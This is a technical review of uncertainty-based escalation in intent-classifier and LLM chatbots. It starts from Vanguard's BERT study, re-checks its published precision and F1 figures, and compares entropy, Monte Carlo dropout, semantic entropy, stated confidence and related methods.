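Before the chatbot, a phone agent who needed help put the client on hold and consulted a group of internal experts. Vanguard wanted the chatbot to answer most of the agents' questions and send the rest to the experts. A wrong answer therefore reached an employee before it reached a client, a safeguard that a public chatbot lacks.

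### Vanguard's data and methods

A business team spent about a year preparing the data. It sorted 22,630 questions into 381 intents and wrote another 17,395 that the chatbot should escalate. Some of these were plainly out of scope, such as "What is a hippopotamus?" Others concerned Vanguard's business but needed a person to find out more, such as "How can we get into an account with only one security question?" A classifier could be certain, and right, that this question is about authentication, so uncertainty about the intent does not help identify such questions for escalation.

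Yu and colleagues trained BERT on four fifths of the in-scope questions. Swapping two letters in one word of each question cut its accuracy from about 94% to 83.5%, and doing so in three words cut it to 52%. The chatbot therefore corrects spelling before it classifies a question.

The simplest escalation method ran each question through the network once and escalated it if the predictive entropy reached a cutoff $b$. The dropout method used 100 passes per question, with a dropout rate of 10% in every layer. The chatbot answered only if an intent's mean probability was above a limit $c$ and its standard deviation over the passes was below a limit $d$. The third method retrained BERT with a 382nd class, "escalate", made up of the escalation questions.

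An optimiser tuned $b$, $c$ and $d$ on in-scope questions that BERT had not seen, mixed with varying numbers of escalation questions. The test set had 906 other in-scope questions and 4,000 escalation questions.

### The published results

The study treats in-scope questions as the positive class. Precision is the share of answered questions that were in scope, recall is the share of in-scope questions that the chatbot answered, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table's third column measures whether the chatbot chose the right intent, which precision, recall and F1 do not. The fourth column shows how many of the escalation questions the chatbot escalated. The last column is recalculated from the recall and the share escalated, using the stated test set.

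| Method | Escalation questions used | Right intent | Escalated | Precision | Recall | F1, printed | F1, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1,000 | 91.9% | 79.3% | 51.4% | 96.7% | 0.671 | 0.67 |
| Entropy | 5,000 | 88.3% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 91.3% | 0.794 | 0.79 |
| Entropy | 8,000 | 85.6% | 93.3% | 74.7% | 88.1% | 0.808 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 10,000 | 81.7% | 95.2% | 79.8% | 83.5% | 0.816 | 0.82 |
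| Dropout | 100 | 88.4% | 86.7% | 90.7% | 93.9% | 0.738 | 0.74 |
| Dropout | 1,000 | 80.1% | 91.8% | 68.8% | 82.7% | 0.751 | 0.76 |
| Dropout | 2,000 | 80.2% | 92.0% | 68.9% | 83.2% | 0.754 | 0.76 |
| Dropout | 3,000 | 74.7% | 92.6% | 63.7% | 84.7% | 0.727 | 0.78 |
| Extra class | 1,000 | 94.2% | 73.6% | 81.0% | 99.7% | 0.894 | 0.63 |
| Extra class | 5,000 | 93.7% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 0.967 | 0.89 |
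| Extra class | 8,000 | 87.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 92.6% | 0.959 | 0.95 |
| Extra class | 10,000 | 82.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 0.923 | 0.92 |

As printed, the best F1 scores were 0.816 for entropy, 0.754 for dropout and 0.967 for the extra class. When each had 1,000 escalation questions, dropout scored higher than entropy, 0.751 to 0.671.

Some of the printed figures can't be right. For dropout with 100 escalation questions, a precision of 90.7% and a recall of 93.9% would give an F1 of 0.92, but the printed F1 is 0.738, which fits a precision of about 61%. There is a smaller inconsistency in the column for 3,000 questions, where the recall and share escalated imply a precision of 72%. That would raise dropout's best F1 to 0.78, still below entropy's.

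The figures for the extra class have a larger problem. With 5,000 escalation questions, it would be expected to answer 894 of the 906 in-scope questions and, wrongly, 220 of the 4,000 others, giving a precision of 80%, not the reported 95.3%. The reported precision is consistent with a test set with about 4,526 in-scope questions, the whole fifth that BERT had not trained on. More in-scope questions raise precision even if the classifier is no better. With 906 in-scope questions, the F1 of 0.967 becomes 0.885, and the best F1 for the extra class is 0.95, with 8,000 escalation questions. The extra class still does best overall, but with only 1,000 escalation questions its F1 falls to 0.63, below both other methods.

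### Why dropout led with 1,000 escalation questions

Yu and colleagues suggest that dropout needs fewer escalation questions because its optimisation problem has constraints for each of the 381 classes. But these constraints are the same two limits repeated for every class, and they add no information about new questions.

A more likely explanation is the mix of questions used for tuning. Optimisation for dropout was so slow that the researchers used only 1,500 in-scope questions, compared with about 3,600 for entropy. The 1,000 escalation questions added to each set therefore made up 40% of the tuning set for dropout but only 22% for entropy. A larger share of escalation questions leads the optimiser to a stricter cutoff, which suits a test set in which 82% of the questions need a human. Entropy's cutoff fell from 2.36 to 0.55 as the number of escalation questions rose from 1,000 to 10,000.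 When escalation questions made up 57–58% of both tuning sets, entropy had an F1 of 0.794 and dropout had 0.754.

The dropout limits also varied erratically. With 3,000 escalation questions, the optimiser set the minimum mean probability at 0.046, so nearly all the decisions depended on the standard deviation. The reported F1 at that setting was the lowest of the four dropout results. The study didn't test the mean probability alone or the entropy of the averaged passes, though Yu and colleagues suggest testing entropy in future work. It therefore doesn't show whether the mean over 100 passes would have done better than a single pass.

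### What the loss function charges for

The optimiser minimised a squared loss with a setting, $\delta$, that controls the penalty for escalation. Each question has a row of 382 labels. The correct intent is labelled 1, the other intents 0, and the last label, for escalation, is always $\delta$. The chatbot's decision is a row of the same length with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two rows.

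For an in-scope question, choosing the right intent gives a loss of $\delta^2$, because only the last entry differs. Choosing a wrong intent gives $2 + \delta^2$, which is 2 higher, and escalating needlessly gives $1 + (1-\delta)^2$, which is $2 - 2\delta$ higher than the loss for the right intent. For a question that needs a human, all 381 intents presumably have the label 0, so answering it gives a loss $2\delta$ higher than escalating it.

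| Mistake | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Needless escalation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Answering a question that needs a human | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the 2021 journal version, Yu and colleagues say that a wrong prediction carries the same penalty as a human's effort at $\delta = 1$ and twice that penalty at $\delta = 0.5$. This implies a ratio of $1/\delta$, but the formula gives $1/(1-\delta)$, which makes the penalties equal at $\delta = 0$ and removes the penalty for escalation at $\delta = 1$. The two ratios match only at 0.5, the value they used, so the published results are unaffected. However, a company that followed the explanation and lowered $\delta$ to make its chatbot more cautious would get fewer escalations.

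Even at 0.5, the loss is an odd fit for the problem. The penalty for answering a question that needs a human is half the penalty for choosing the wrong intent, although the phone agent gets a wrong answer either way.

### The same methods on a more ordinary mix

Few companies would run a chatbot if 82% of its messages needed a human, so this example assumes that 200 of every 1,000 do and that each method keeps the rates in the results table. Subtracting the share with the right intent from recall gives the share of in-scope messages that the chatbot answers wrongly. Each human answer again costs 2, and each mistake costs 10.

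| Method and escalation questions used | Answered correctly | Wrong intent | Escalated needlessly | Needed a human but answered | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, 1,000 | 735 | 38 | 26 | 42 | 0.96 | 1,169 |
| Entropy, 5,000 | 706 | 24 | 70 | 18 | 0.94 | 920 |
| Entropy, 10,000 | 654 | 14 | 132 | 10 | 0.90 | 885 |
| Dropout, 100 | 707 | 44 | 49 | 27 | 0.95 | 1,150 |
| Dropout, 1,000 | 641 | 21 | 138 | 16 | 0.90 | 1,013 |
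| Dropout, 2,000 | 642 | 24 | 134 | 16 | 0.90 | 1,034 |
| Extra class, 1,000 | 754 | 44 | 2 | 53 | 0.97 | 1,267 |
| Extra class, 5,000 | 750 | 40 | 10 | 11 | 0.99 | 909 |
| Extra class, 8,000 | 702 | 39 | 59 | 1 | 0.96 | 920 |

With 1,000 escalation questions, dropout no longer leads in F1, scoring 0.90 against 0.96 for entropy. But F1 is a poor guide to cost. At these prices, dropout still costs less than entropy because it makes fewer than half as many mistakes. If a mistake costs 4 instead of 10, entropy costs less, at about 689 against 792 for dropout.

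A more informative comparison uses settings at which the two methods answer about the same number of messages correctly. Entropy tuned with 5,000 escalation questions and dropout tuned with 100 both answer about 707 correctly, but entropy makes 42 mistakes and dropout makes 71. At a stricter setting, entropy answers 654 correctly with 24 mistakes, and dropout answers 642 correctly with 40. In this study, entropy from a single pass separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than the dropout rule based on 100 passes.

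A classifier with the extra class learns to recognise questions like those the business team wrote, but it still gives about 40 in-scope messages the wrong intent. A strict entropy cutoff catches more of these errors, so entropy has the lowest cost in the table. If a mistake is assigned a cost of only 4, the extra class with 5,000 escalation questions has the lowest cost, at about 603.

All these figures depend on the rates carrying over to real traffic. The business team wrote the escalation questions by hand, and agents may ask quite different ones during a call.

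### Why Vanguard deployed entropy

Vanguard deployed single-pass entropy even though the extra class had the best scores. Yu and colleagues warned that the extra class works only if the boundary it learns also holds for new kinds of escalation question, which they said it often does not in practice. Entropy also leaves the intent classifier unchanged, so a company can adjust the cutoff without retraining.

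Yu and colleagues chose entropy over dropout because entropy's optimisation problem was much faster to solve. But they also checked the two dropout limits by trying every combination on a 100 by 100 grid. Testing those 10,000 combinations takes little time once the passes are saved, so the slow optimiser was unnecessary, and its speed isn't a strong argument against dropout in general. The results and the 100 passes needed for every live question are better reasons to avoid dropout.

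### Finding ordinary mistakes in text

Other studies of text classification have also found that dropout has little advantage on familiar data. A 2023 study compared softmax scores with dropout on five datasets: newsgroup posts, product reviews, film reviews, single sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and Wikipedia text that may need a citation. It ranked the test examples by uncertainty, removed the least certain, and measured performance on the rest. The dropout method used 50 passes and applied dropout only near the end of the network.

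The table gives a BERT-based classifier's results on four of the datasets after removing the least certain 40% of examples. The score is accuracy for product reviews and F1 for the others. The last column gives the results when examples are ranked by how evenly the passes split their votes between classes.

| Dataset | Softmax, one pass | Mean of dropout passes | Votes of dropout passes |
|---|---|---|---|
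| Product reviews | 88.5% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Film reviews | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Sentiment sentences | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Wikipedia citations | 98.7% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

No method was best on every dataset, and the differences were mostly small. The votes did worst on two datasets, probably because all 50 passes chose the same class for most examples, which left those examples tied. The dropout passes took about ten times as long as softmax.

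Dropout did help when random noise was added to the numbers that represent newsgroup posts, which made the inputs less like the training data. Softmax became highly overconfident, while dropout's confidence stayed closer to its accuracy. Dropout was active only near the end of the network, so these results may understate the benefit of using it throughout.

Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, used dropout to escalate messages from a small classifier to a larger language model rather than to a person. They ran 5, 10 or 20 dropout passes on each message and counted how many different intents ranked first. Under the printed rule, a message is uncertain if this count is "greater than 1 or less than M/2", where M is the number of passes. Every message would meet that condition, so "or" presumably means "and". With "and", a message whose ten passes pick five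 or more different intents still stays with the small classifier, although one might expect such wide disagreement for an out-of-scope message. Arora and colleagues say only that they added the upper limit for stability.

Across six datasets, the small classifier had an average F1 of 0.658 and the language model, Claude 3 Haiku, had 0.736. Combining them with 20 passes gave 0.697, halfway between the two, and took 1.29 seconds per message instead of 2.35. Ten passes gave 0.696, so doubling them barely changed F1.

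The share of messages sent to the language model can be estimated from the times. A pass takes about 0.03 seconds, so 20 passes in sequence take 0.6, nearly half of the total. The remaining 0.69 seconds would correspond to sending about 29% of messages. Sending 29% at random would give only roughly 29% of the improvement, so dropout did identify messages on which the larger model helped. But Arora and colleagues didn't test whether a softmax score from a single pass would have done as well.

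Dropout performed much worse on unfamiliar data. Two of the datasets shared training questions about shopping. On test questions from the same shopping assistant, dropout achieved 48% of the possible improvement, but on questions from an online forum it achieved only 16%. The small classifier detected none of the forum's out-of-scope questions, so an uncertainty estimate was most needed there, but its dropout passes apparently agreed on many wrong answers.

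A wrong answer can also cause mistakes later in a conversation. Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Conversational Question Answering with Answer Selection based on Calibrated Confidence*, studied systems that answer a series of questions about a text and use their own earlier answers as context. One version removed earlier answers whose probability was too low, and another removed those whose entropy over dropout passes was too high. Both first adjusted the scores by temperature scaling. Filtering improved performance over using every earlier answer. The system decided only which answers to keep as context, and dropping a correct one does less harm than needlessly interrupting a customer.

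### Finding out-of-scope messages

In theory, dropout should be most useful for out-of-scope messages. Many studies use CLINC150, a dataset from Larson and colleagues with 150 intents and 1,000 out-of-scope test messages. The table combines two sets of results on CLINC150. Out-of-scope messages are the positive class here, unlike in the Vanguard study, so recall is the share of out-of-scope messages that a method caught.

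| Method | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, one pass, top probability | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| BERT, one pass, entropy | 68.8% | 69.0% |
| BERT, 100 dropout passes, top mean probability | 69.6% | 71.3% |
| BERT, 100 dropout passes, entropy | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| RoBERTa, extra out-of-scope class | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no training examples | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The four BERT results come from *Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022). Dropout raises F1 by 18.5 points over the top softmax probability from a single pass, but calculating the entropy of that same pass raises it by 16.2. When entropy is already the score, 100 dropout passes add only 3.9 points. A company that uses the top probability should therefore try entropy before adding repeated passes.

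Wu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that dropout should work. By the law of large numbers, they claim, the average prediction for an out-of-scope message approaches an even spread over all the intents as the number of passes grows. But the law guarantees only that the average approaches its expected value, which need not be an even spread. Their measurements, for a smaller recurrent network, imply that the entropy of out-of-scope predictions rose from about 1.4 nats on an ordinary pass to 2.8 with 1,000 dropout passes, while an even spread over 150 intents would give 5.0. For in-scope messages, entropy rose from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the gap between the two groups did widen.

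The paper's claim about inference time needs a similar correction. It reports that ten passes improved F1 by a third while adding only 0.41% to the inference time. The total rose from 240.00 to 240.98 seconds, but according to the appendix, training this network took about four minutes, so the 240 seconds almost certainly include training. Judging by the time each added pass took, a single pass over the 5,500 test messages takes a little over 0.1 seconds. Ten passes therefore take about ten times as long as one when only inference is counted.

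The dropout rate also affected the results. Wu and colleagues trained their networks at a rate of 0.5 but ran the test passes at 0.7. With the recurrent network and 100 passes, this gave an F1 of 70.1%, compared with 60.8% at a rate of 0.3. In Gal and Ghahramani's theory, training and testing use the same rate. Choosing 0.7 because it works better treats dropout as a way to disturb the network and see whether its prediction changes. This is closer to the ensemble interpretation than to the Bayesian one.

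Dropout can look good when the test is easy, as it was for one medical chatbot. In *Robust Intent Classification using Bayesian LSTM for Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, Aftab, Gautam and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network to sort descriptions of symptoms into 25 intents, such as knee pain or feeling dizzy. It classified 99.4% of the test messages correctly. They then ran it on the 1,000 out-of-scope messages from CLINC150 and measured the entropy of the average prediction over 100 passes. The mean entropy was 0.098 for the symptom messages and 2.025 for the out-of-scope ones. For example, the network classified a question about a microwave's warranty as a skin issue, with an entropy of 2.302. The researchers propose that in such cases the chatbot ask the user to rephrase or hand over to a clinician.

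Average entropies don't show how many messages a threshold would misclassify. In the published examples, "am i connected to wifi" has an entropy of 1.057 and a description of vertigo has 0.507, so the two groups come closer than the means suggest. The off-topic test messages were also very far from medicine. Aftab and colleagues describe a harder case, in which someone asks a Covid symptom checker about diabetes, but they didn't test anything like it. They also didn't measure the entropy of a single ordinary pass through the model, which might have separated messages about microwaves from messages about knee pain just as well.

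Broader comparisons mostly favour methods other than dropout. In *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) tested eight models, two of which used dropout passes, on English, Danish and Finnish text. The English dataset was CLINC150. Pretrained models and ensembles did best overall. More training data sometimes made the uncertainty estimates worse on unfamiliar text. When Ulmer and colleagues examined individual sentences, they also found that total uncertainty seemed to consist mostly of data uncertainty, which may help to explain why averaging many passes adds so little to the entropy of a single pass.

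Two more recent studies compared dropout with ensembles on sentiment classification. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) found that dropout came close to an ensemble in accuracy but was worse at detecting unfamiliar text. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which describes a software library for such comparisons, also found the ensemble best overall and reported that dropout improved only the detection of unfamiliar text. Both studies built the ensemble from three classifiers on top of a single shared BERT instead of three full copies of the network.

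Dropout has a somewhat better record on calibration. *On the Calibration and Uncertainty with Pólya-Gamma Augmentation for Dialog Retrieval Models* (2023) tested systems that choose a reply from a list of candidates. Dropout and ensembles were both better calibrated than ordinary BERT, but still poorly calibrated. The paper's own method, which uses a Gaussian process, needed at most an eighth of the inference time of either.

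### Newer detectors

Recent methods for detecting out-of-scope messages often measure how far a message lies from the training messages, which requires only one pass through the model. In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) use a small language model to turn each message into a list of numbers. They then learn boundaries around clusters of training messages and reject any message that falls outside them. On CLINC150, BANKING77 and a set of programming questions, their method detected out-of-scope messages better than the methods they compared it with.

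Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, applied a similar idea to a commercial system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. Their score measures the error in reconstructing a message's representation from those of the training messages. If the score is high, a fine-tuned language model either chooses among the classifier's top three intents or declares the message out of scope, and the system can then pass the conversation to a human agent. They criticise the method of Arora and colleagues as harder to scale because it needs repeated dropout passes.

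The system of Zaera and colleagues had an average F1 of 0.761 on three public datasets, compared with 0.725 for the better of two dropout-based combinations. This doesn't show that the new score is better than dropout, because most of the gain came from the fine-tuned language model and not from choosing which messages to send to it. Sending it every message gave 0.757, while the system without fine-tuning reached only 0.628. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, also from 2025, kept the approach of Arora and colleagues but replaced the dropout passes with five separately fine-tuned models and used the standard deviation of their probabilities.

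The last two rows of the CLINC150 table come from Rodrigues and Vas's *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU* (2026). They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with an extra class for out-of-scope messages, and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model that saw only the list of intents. The extra class caught 58.1% of the out-of-scope messages, while Vanguard's version caught at least 94.5% once it had at least 5,000 escalation questions. RoBERTa had only about 250 out-of-scope training examples, which supports Yu and colleagues' warning that an extra class depends on examples that represent what users will ask.

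RoBERTa missed more out-of-scope messages than Claude but needlessly rejected fewer in-scope ones. At the rates Rodrigues and Vas report, RoBERTa would miss 84 of 200 out-of-scope messages and reject about 2 of 800 in-scope ones, while Claude would miss 29 and reject about 28. Claude was also less accurate on in-scope messages, at 89.2% against 96.0%, and took 981 milliseconds per message, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa. Even 100 dropout passes through RoBERTa, run one after another, would take about a quarter as long as one call to Claude.

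## Escalation in chatbots built on large language models

An intent classifier chooses from a fixed list, so every dropout pass gives probabilities for the same intents and a program can compare them directly. A large language model writes its reply one token at a time, and the wording can change between runs while the meaning stays the same. Asked how long a refund takes, it may write "Refunds take five working days" on one run and "You'll have your money back within a week" on the next. A program that compared only the words would miss that these replies agree, and would match the first more closely with "Refunds take fifteen working days", which gives a different answer.

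Repeated passes also require more computation. A chatbot can either generate a whole reply under each set of dropout masks, or generate one reply and rescore it by computing the probability of each of its tokens under each new set of masks. A language model generates tokens one at a time, but it can rescore all the tokens of a finished reply at once. For a reply of 150 tokens and 20 passes, generating takes 3,000 steps, while rescoring takes the original 150 plus 20 larger ones. Rescoring shows how probable one reply remains under different masks, but not which other replies the network might have generated.

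### Most large language models train without dropout

Monte Carlo dropout was attractive partly because many networks already used dropout in training, but most large language models don't. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Liu, Bauer and Manning report that BERT, GPT-2 and T5, all released by 2020, used a dropout rate of 0.1, while the developers of the LLaMA models don't mention dropout. That omission is weaker evidence than a stated rate of zero, but *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) also describes dropout as largely abandoned in models with billions of parameters.

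Dropout prevents overfitting, but a model that sees each piece of text only once has little chance to overfit. Liu, Bauer and Manning pretrained a BERT model and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at different dropout rates. The models trained without dropout were better at predicting held-out text and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. They also did slightly better on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it.

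Fine-tuning is different because it often goes over a small dataset several times. Liu, Bauer and Manning switched dropout on when they fine-tuned their BERT models. A company that fine-tunes an open model can do the same. A company that rents a model through an online interface usually can't, because it receives text and sometimes token probabilities but has no access to the layers where dropout would go.

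### Forcing dropout on

An engineer can switch on any dropout layers that remain in a model's code, even if they were off during training. In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) do this for distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". They want the student's training to ignore the teacher's uncertain predictions.

They turn on all dropout layers, set the dropout rate in the attention layers to 0.1, and run three passes over each sequence. At every token, they compute the mutual information of the three sets of next-token probabilities, which measures how much the passes disagree. They average this over the sequence to get a score. The student skips an update when the teacher's score is high compared with its recent scores and the student's is low.

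Averaging mutual information over tokens can hide disagreement between passes about the one word that matters. Suppose a 40-token reply has a mutual information of 0.6 nats at the number of days a refund takes and 0.01 at every other token. The average is 0.025. A harmless reply with 0.05 at every token, perhaps because the passes assign different probabilities to alternative phrasings, scores twice as high. A chatbot that escalated on the average would send the harmless reply to a human before the one with the uncertain refund time.

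Sengupta and colleagues tested whether forced dropout gives a usable signal on two teacher models, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B. All 500 test sequences had mutual information above zero, with means of 0.049 for GPT2-XL and 0.152 for OPT-2.7B. Random masks will almost always cause some disagreement, so this shows only that the score varies, not that it is higher for wrong answers. GPT-2 was trained with dropout.

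A test with a third teacher, OpenLLaMA-7B, is more informative. A separate language model graded the teacher's factual accuracy from 0 to 100. The average was 25.2 on sequences where the rule called for the student to skip and 28.6 on the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), nor was the result of a second check (p = 0.26). Sengupta and colleagues therefore don't claim that the rule picks out false statements. The rule did improve many of the students, but that doesn't show that dropout disagreement would identify wrong answers to customers.

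The three passes lengthened training by 42% on instruction-following data and by about 170% on code. Sengupta and colleagues accept this because distillation happens once, before the model goes into use. A chatbot would have to run the extra passes for every reply.

Forced dropout can also make predictions less accurate. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 small language models, with 4 million to 355 million parameters, to make true-or-false judgements. Half of the test items asked whether an answer fitted a question about a Wikipedia passage, and half asked whether a sentence was a plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They compared ordinary predictions with those from 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. Ten of the 19 models were less accurate with dropout. The accuracy of a RoBERTa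 model already specialised in question answering fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than guessing.

Caiado and Hahsler's measurements don't fully support their conclusion that Monte Carlo dropout is unsuitable for the models that lost accuracy. They scored each pass separately and averaged the 100 accuracies, whereas Monte Carlo dropout averages the probabilities first. If three passes assign the correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their method gives an accuracy of 67%, whereas Monte Carlo dropout would choose the correct answer because its mean probability is 0.7. They also describe all ten losses as severe, but the fifth largest was only 4.4 percentage points, or about nine of the 200 test items. One model's accuracy also varied between passes with dropout supposedly off, so some randomness must have remained.

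A simpler explanation for their finding that heavy dropout harms memory far more than reasoning is that most models had little reasoning accuracy to lose. Even the five best scored only 46% to 67% on the reasoning items, where guessing gives 50%.

### Does forced dropout keep a Bayesian meaning?

Gal and Ghahramani's argument holds only if the forward passes sample from the distribution that training fitted. Training without dropout fits a single set of weights, so turning dropout on afterwards samples from a distribution that training never fitted.

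If a network was trained without dropout, a large spread over dropout passes may reflect how it stores a well-known fact rather than uncertainty about it. Suppose a score of 1 is the sum of the contributions of two units, which could be 0.5 each, or 10 and −9. Without dropout, both arrangements fit the data equally well, and only weight decay favours the first. At a dropout rate of 0.1, with surviving outputs scaled up as usual, the standard deviation over passes is 0.24 for the first arrangement and 4.5 for the second. Training with dropout would therefore penalise the second heavily, while training without it might produce either.

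*Don't Drop Dropout* provides some indirect evidence that training determines how much disruption a model tolerates. It studies the removal of whole layers during training and reports that a higher average removal rate predicts better tolerance of skipped layers in the finished model.

Dropout in language models departs from the theory in two further ways. The derivation assumes that dropout switches off all the weights leading out of a unit, but attention dropout removes the link between the token being processed and an earlier one, and that link doesn't correspond to any row of a weight matrix. Software also normally draws a new mask for every token. If a mask represents one plausible model, it should stay the same for the whole reply, because otherwise each token comes from a different model.

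Forced dropout is therefore better understood as a sensitivity test, which disturbs the network and measures how much the output changes. It may still predict errors, but a company would have to check this on its own labelled replies. If the company fine-tunes the model with dropout and keeps the same rate when generating replies, the Bayesian argument covers at best the weights that fine-tuning changed, and the objections to that argument still apply.

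*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader problem, which is that dividing uncertainty into a data part and a model part requires a distribution over the model's parameters. Large language models have too many parameters for this to be practical, and their developers often keep the parameters private.

### Random noise instead of dropout

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, also wanted to vary the model, but considered dropout infeasible because many popular language models don't include it. Instead, for each answer, they draw one vector of small positive random numbers and add it to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers. The vector stays the same for every token, so the same altered model writes the whole answer. They generate ten answers this way, still sampling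 words at random as usual, and compute the entropy of the final answers.

They tested whether this entropy separates right from wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Mathematics, no noise | Mathematics, noise | Trivia, no noise | Trivia, noise |
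|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51.4% | 57.1% | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.5% | 82.7% | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.9% | 72.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9% | 78.5% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.2% | 79.3% | 73.4% | 75.1% |

Noise helped by two to seven points in mathematics but by at most two on factual questions. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues suggest that uncertainty builds up over the steps of a calculation. Questions about refund periods or opening hours more closely resemble the factual questions, so the gain for a customer-service chatbot would probably be the smaller one.

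They describe the noise as sampling from a stand-in for the posterior. But they choose its size by trying several values on validation data, so the method is a sensitivity test, like forced dropout. Its advantage is that it needs no dropout layers, though it needs access to the model's activations.

### Semantic entropy

Other methods leave the model unchanged. Language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so asking the same question several times gives different replies without any dropout. Semantic entropy measures how much these replies differ in meaning. It has four steps:

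1. Sample several replies to the same question.
2. Compare the replies in pairs. Two replies belong together if each one implies the other, which a separate language model judges.
3. Add up the probability of the replies in each group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

The second step has to test for implication in both directions. "Refunds take five working days by card" implies that refunds can go to a card, but "Refunds can go to a card" doesn't imply that they take five working days.

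Suppose a chatbot samples ten replies about refunds, all worded differently. Six say five working days, three say ten, and one says that the item is not refundable. If every reply counts equally, the groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90 \text{ nats.}$$

If all ten replies had meant five working days but each been worded differently, the semantic entropy would be zero. Entropy over exact wordings would be $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats in both cases.

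The standard version weights each reply by the probability the model gave it, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Suppose two replies with the same meaning have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.08, and a third with a different meaning has 0.05. Adding the probabilities within each meaning gives totals of 0.20 and 0.05. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes the usual next step, which is to rescale these totals so they sum to one. The results are 0.8 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.50 nats. A company without access to token probabilities can instead count the replies with each meaning.

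Generating ten replies takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 90 further judgements. Semantic entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong. If a customer asks how to return a parcel, "take it to a shop" and "send it by post" don't imply each other, but both may be correct. For classifiers, this would be called data uncertainty. A clarifying question may help, but escalating the conversation probably won't.

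### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to prompt the model for a confidence score along with its reply and escalate if the score is too low. A variant prompts the model to judge whether its own reply is true, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence score. Neither method needs repeated sampling, and the first works with any model that returns text.

A model's stated confidence score is generated text, so it may not match how often the model is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that changing the prompt doesn't consistently remove overconfidence, although combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help.

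Training can help by penalising the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 70% of the time on some type of question, always stating 0.95 gives an average penalty of 0.27, while stating 0.7 gives 0.21, the lowest possible average. The penalty therefore rewards stated confidence that matches the model's accuracy, but the company needs replies that someone has marked as right or wrong.

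A model's stated confidence only partly matches its internal probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on classification tasks. Confidence based on token probabilities rose with stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. Entropy over the answer options was generally less closely related to stated confidence, and in many cases it rose when stated confidence did, instead of falling. A threshold that works for one measure therefore can't be reused for another.

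### Classifiers on internal activations

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its hidden state, which every layer updates. A company with access to these numbers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from them. It collects replies that people have marked as right or wrong and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart by their hidden states. The probe can then estimate the chance of an error in a new reply from its hidden state, so the model needs to generate the reply only once.

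Liang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to examine a model's hidden state for signs of error. The model computes token probabilities from the hidden state, and the tokens determine the meaning of the reply. Each step can lose information about an error but cannot add any, so the hidden state contains at least as much of this information as the replies do.

But a probe needs labelled examples to learn where that information is. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues warn that such classifiers can fail when the questions in use differ from those in training. Out-of-scope questions differ in this way. A probe trained on billing and shipping replies may recognise an unfamiliar request no better than the extra class in Vanguard's classifier would if it were trained on the wrong examples.

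### Bayesian adapters

Approximating a posterior over billions of weights is impractical, but companies often fine-tune only a small addition to the model, called an adapter. LoRA, a common type of adapter, leaves each large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

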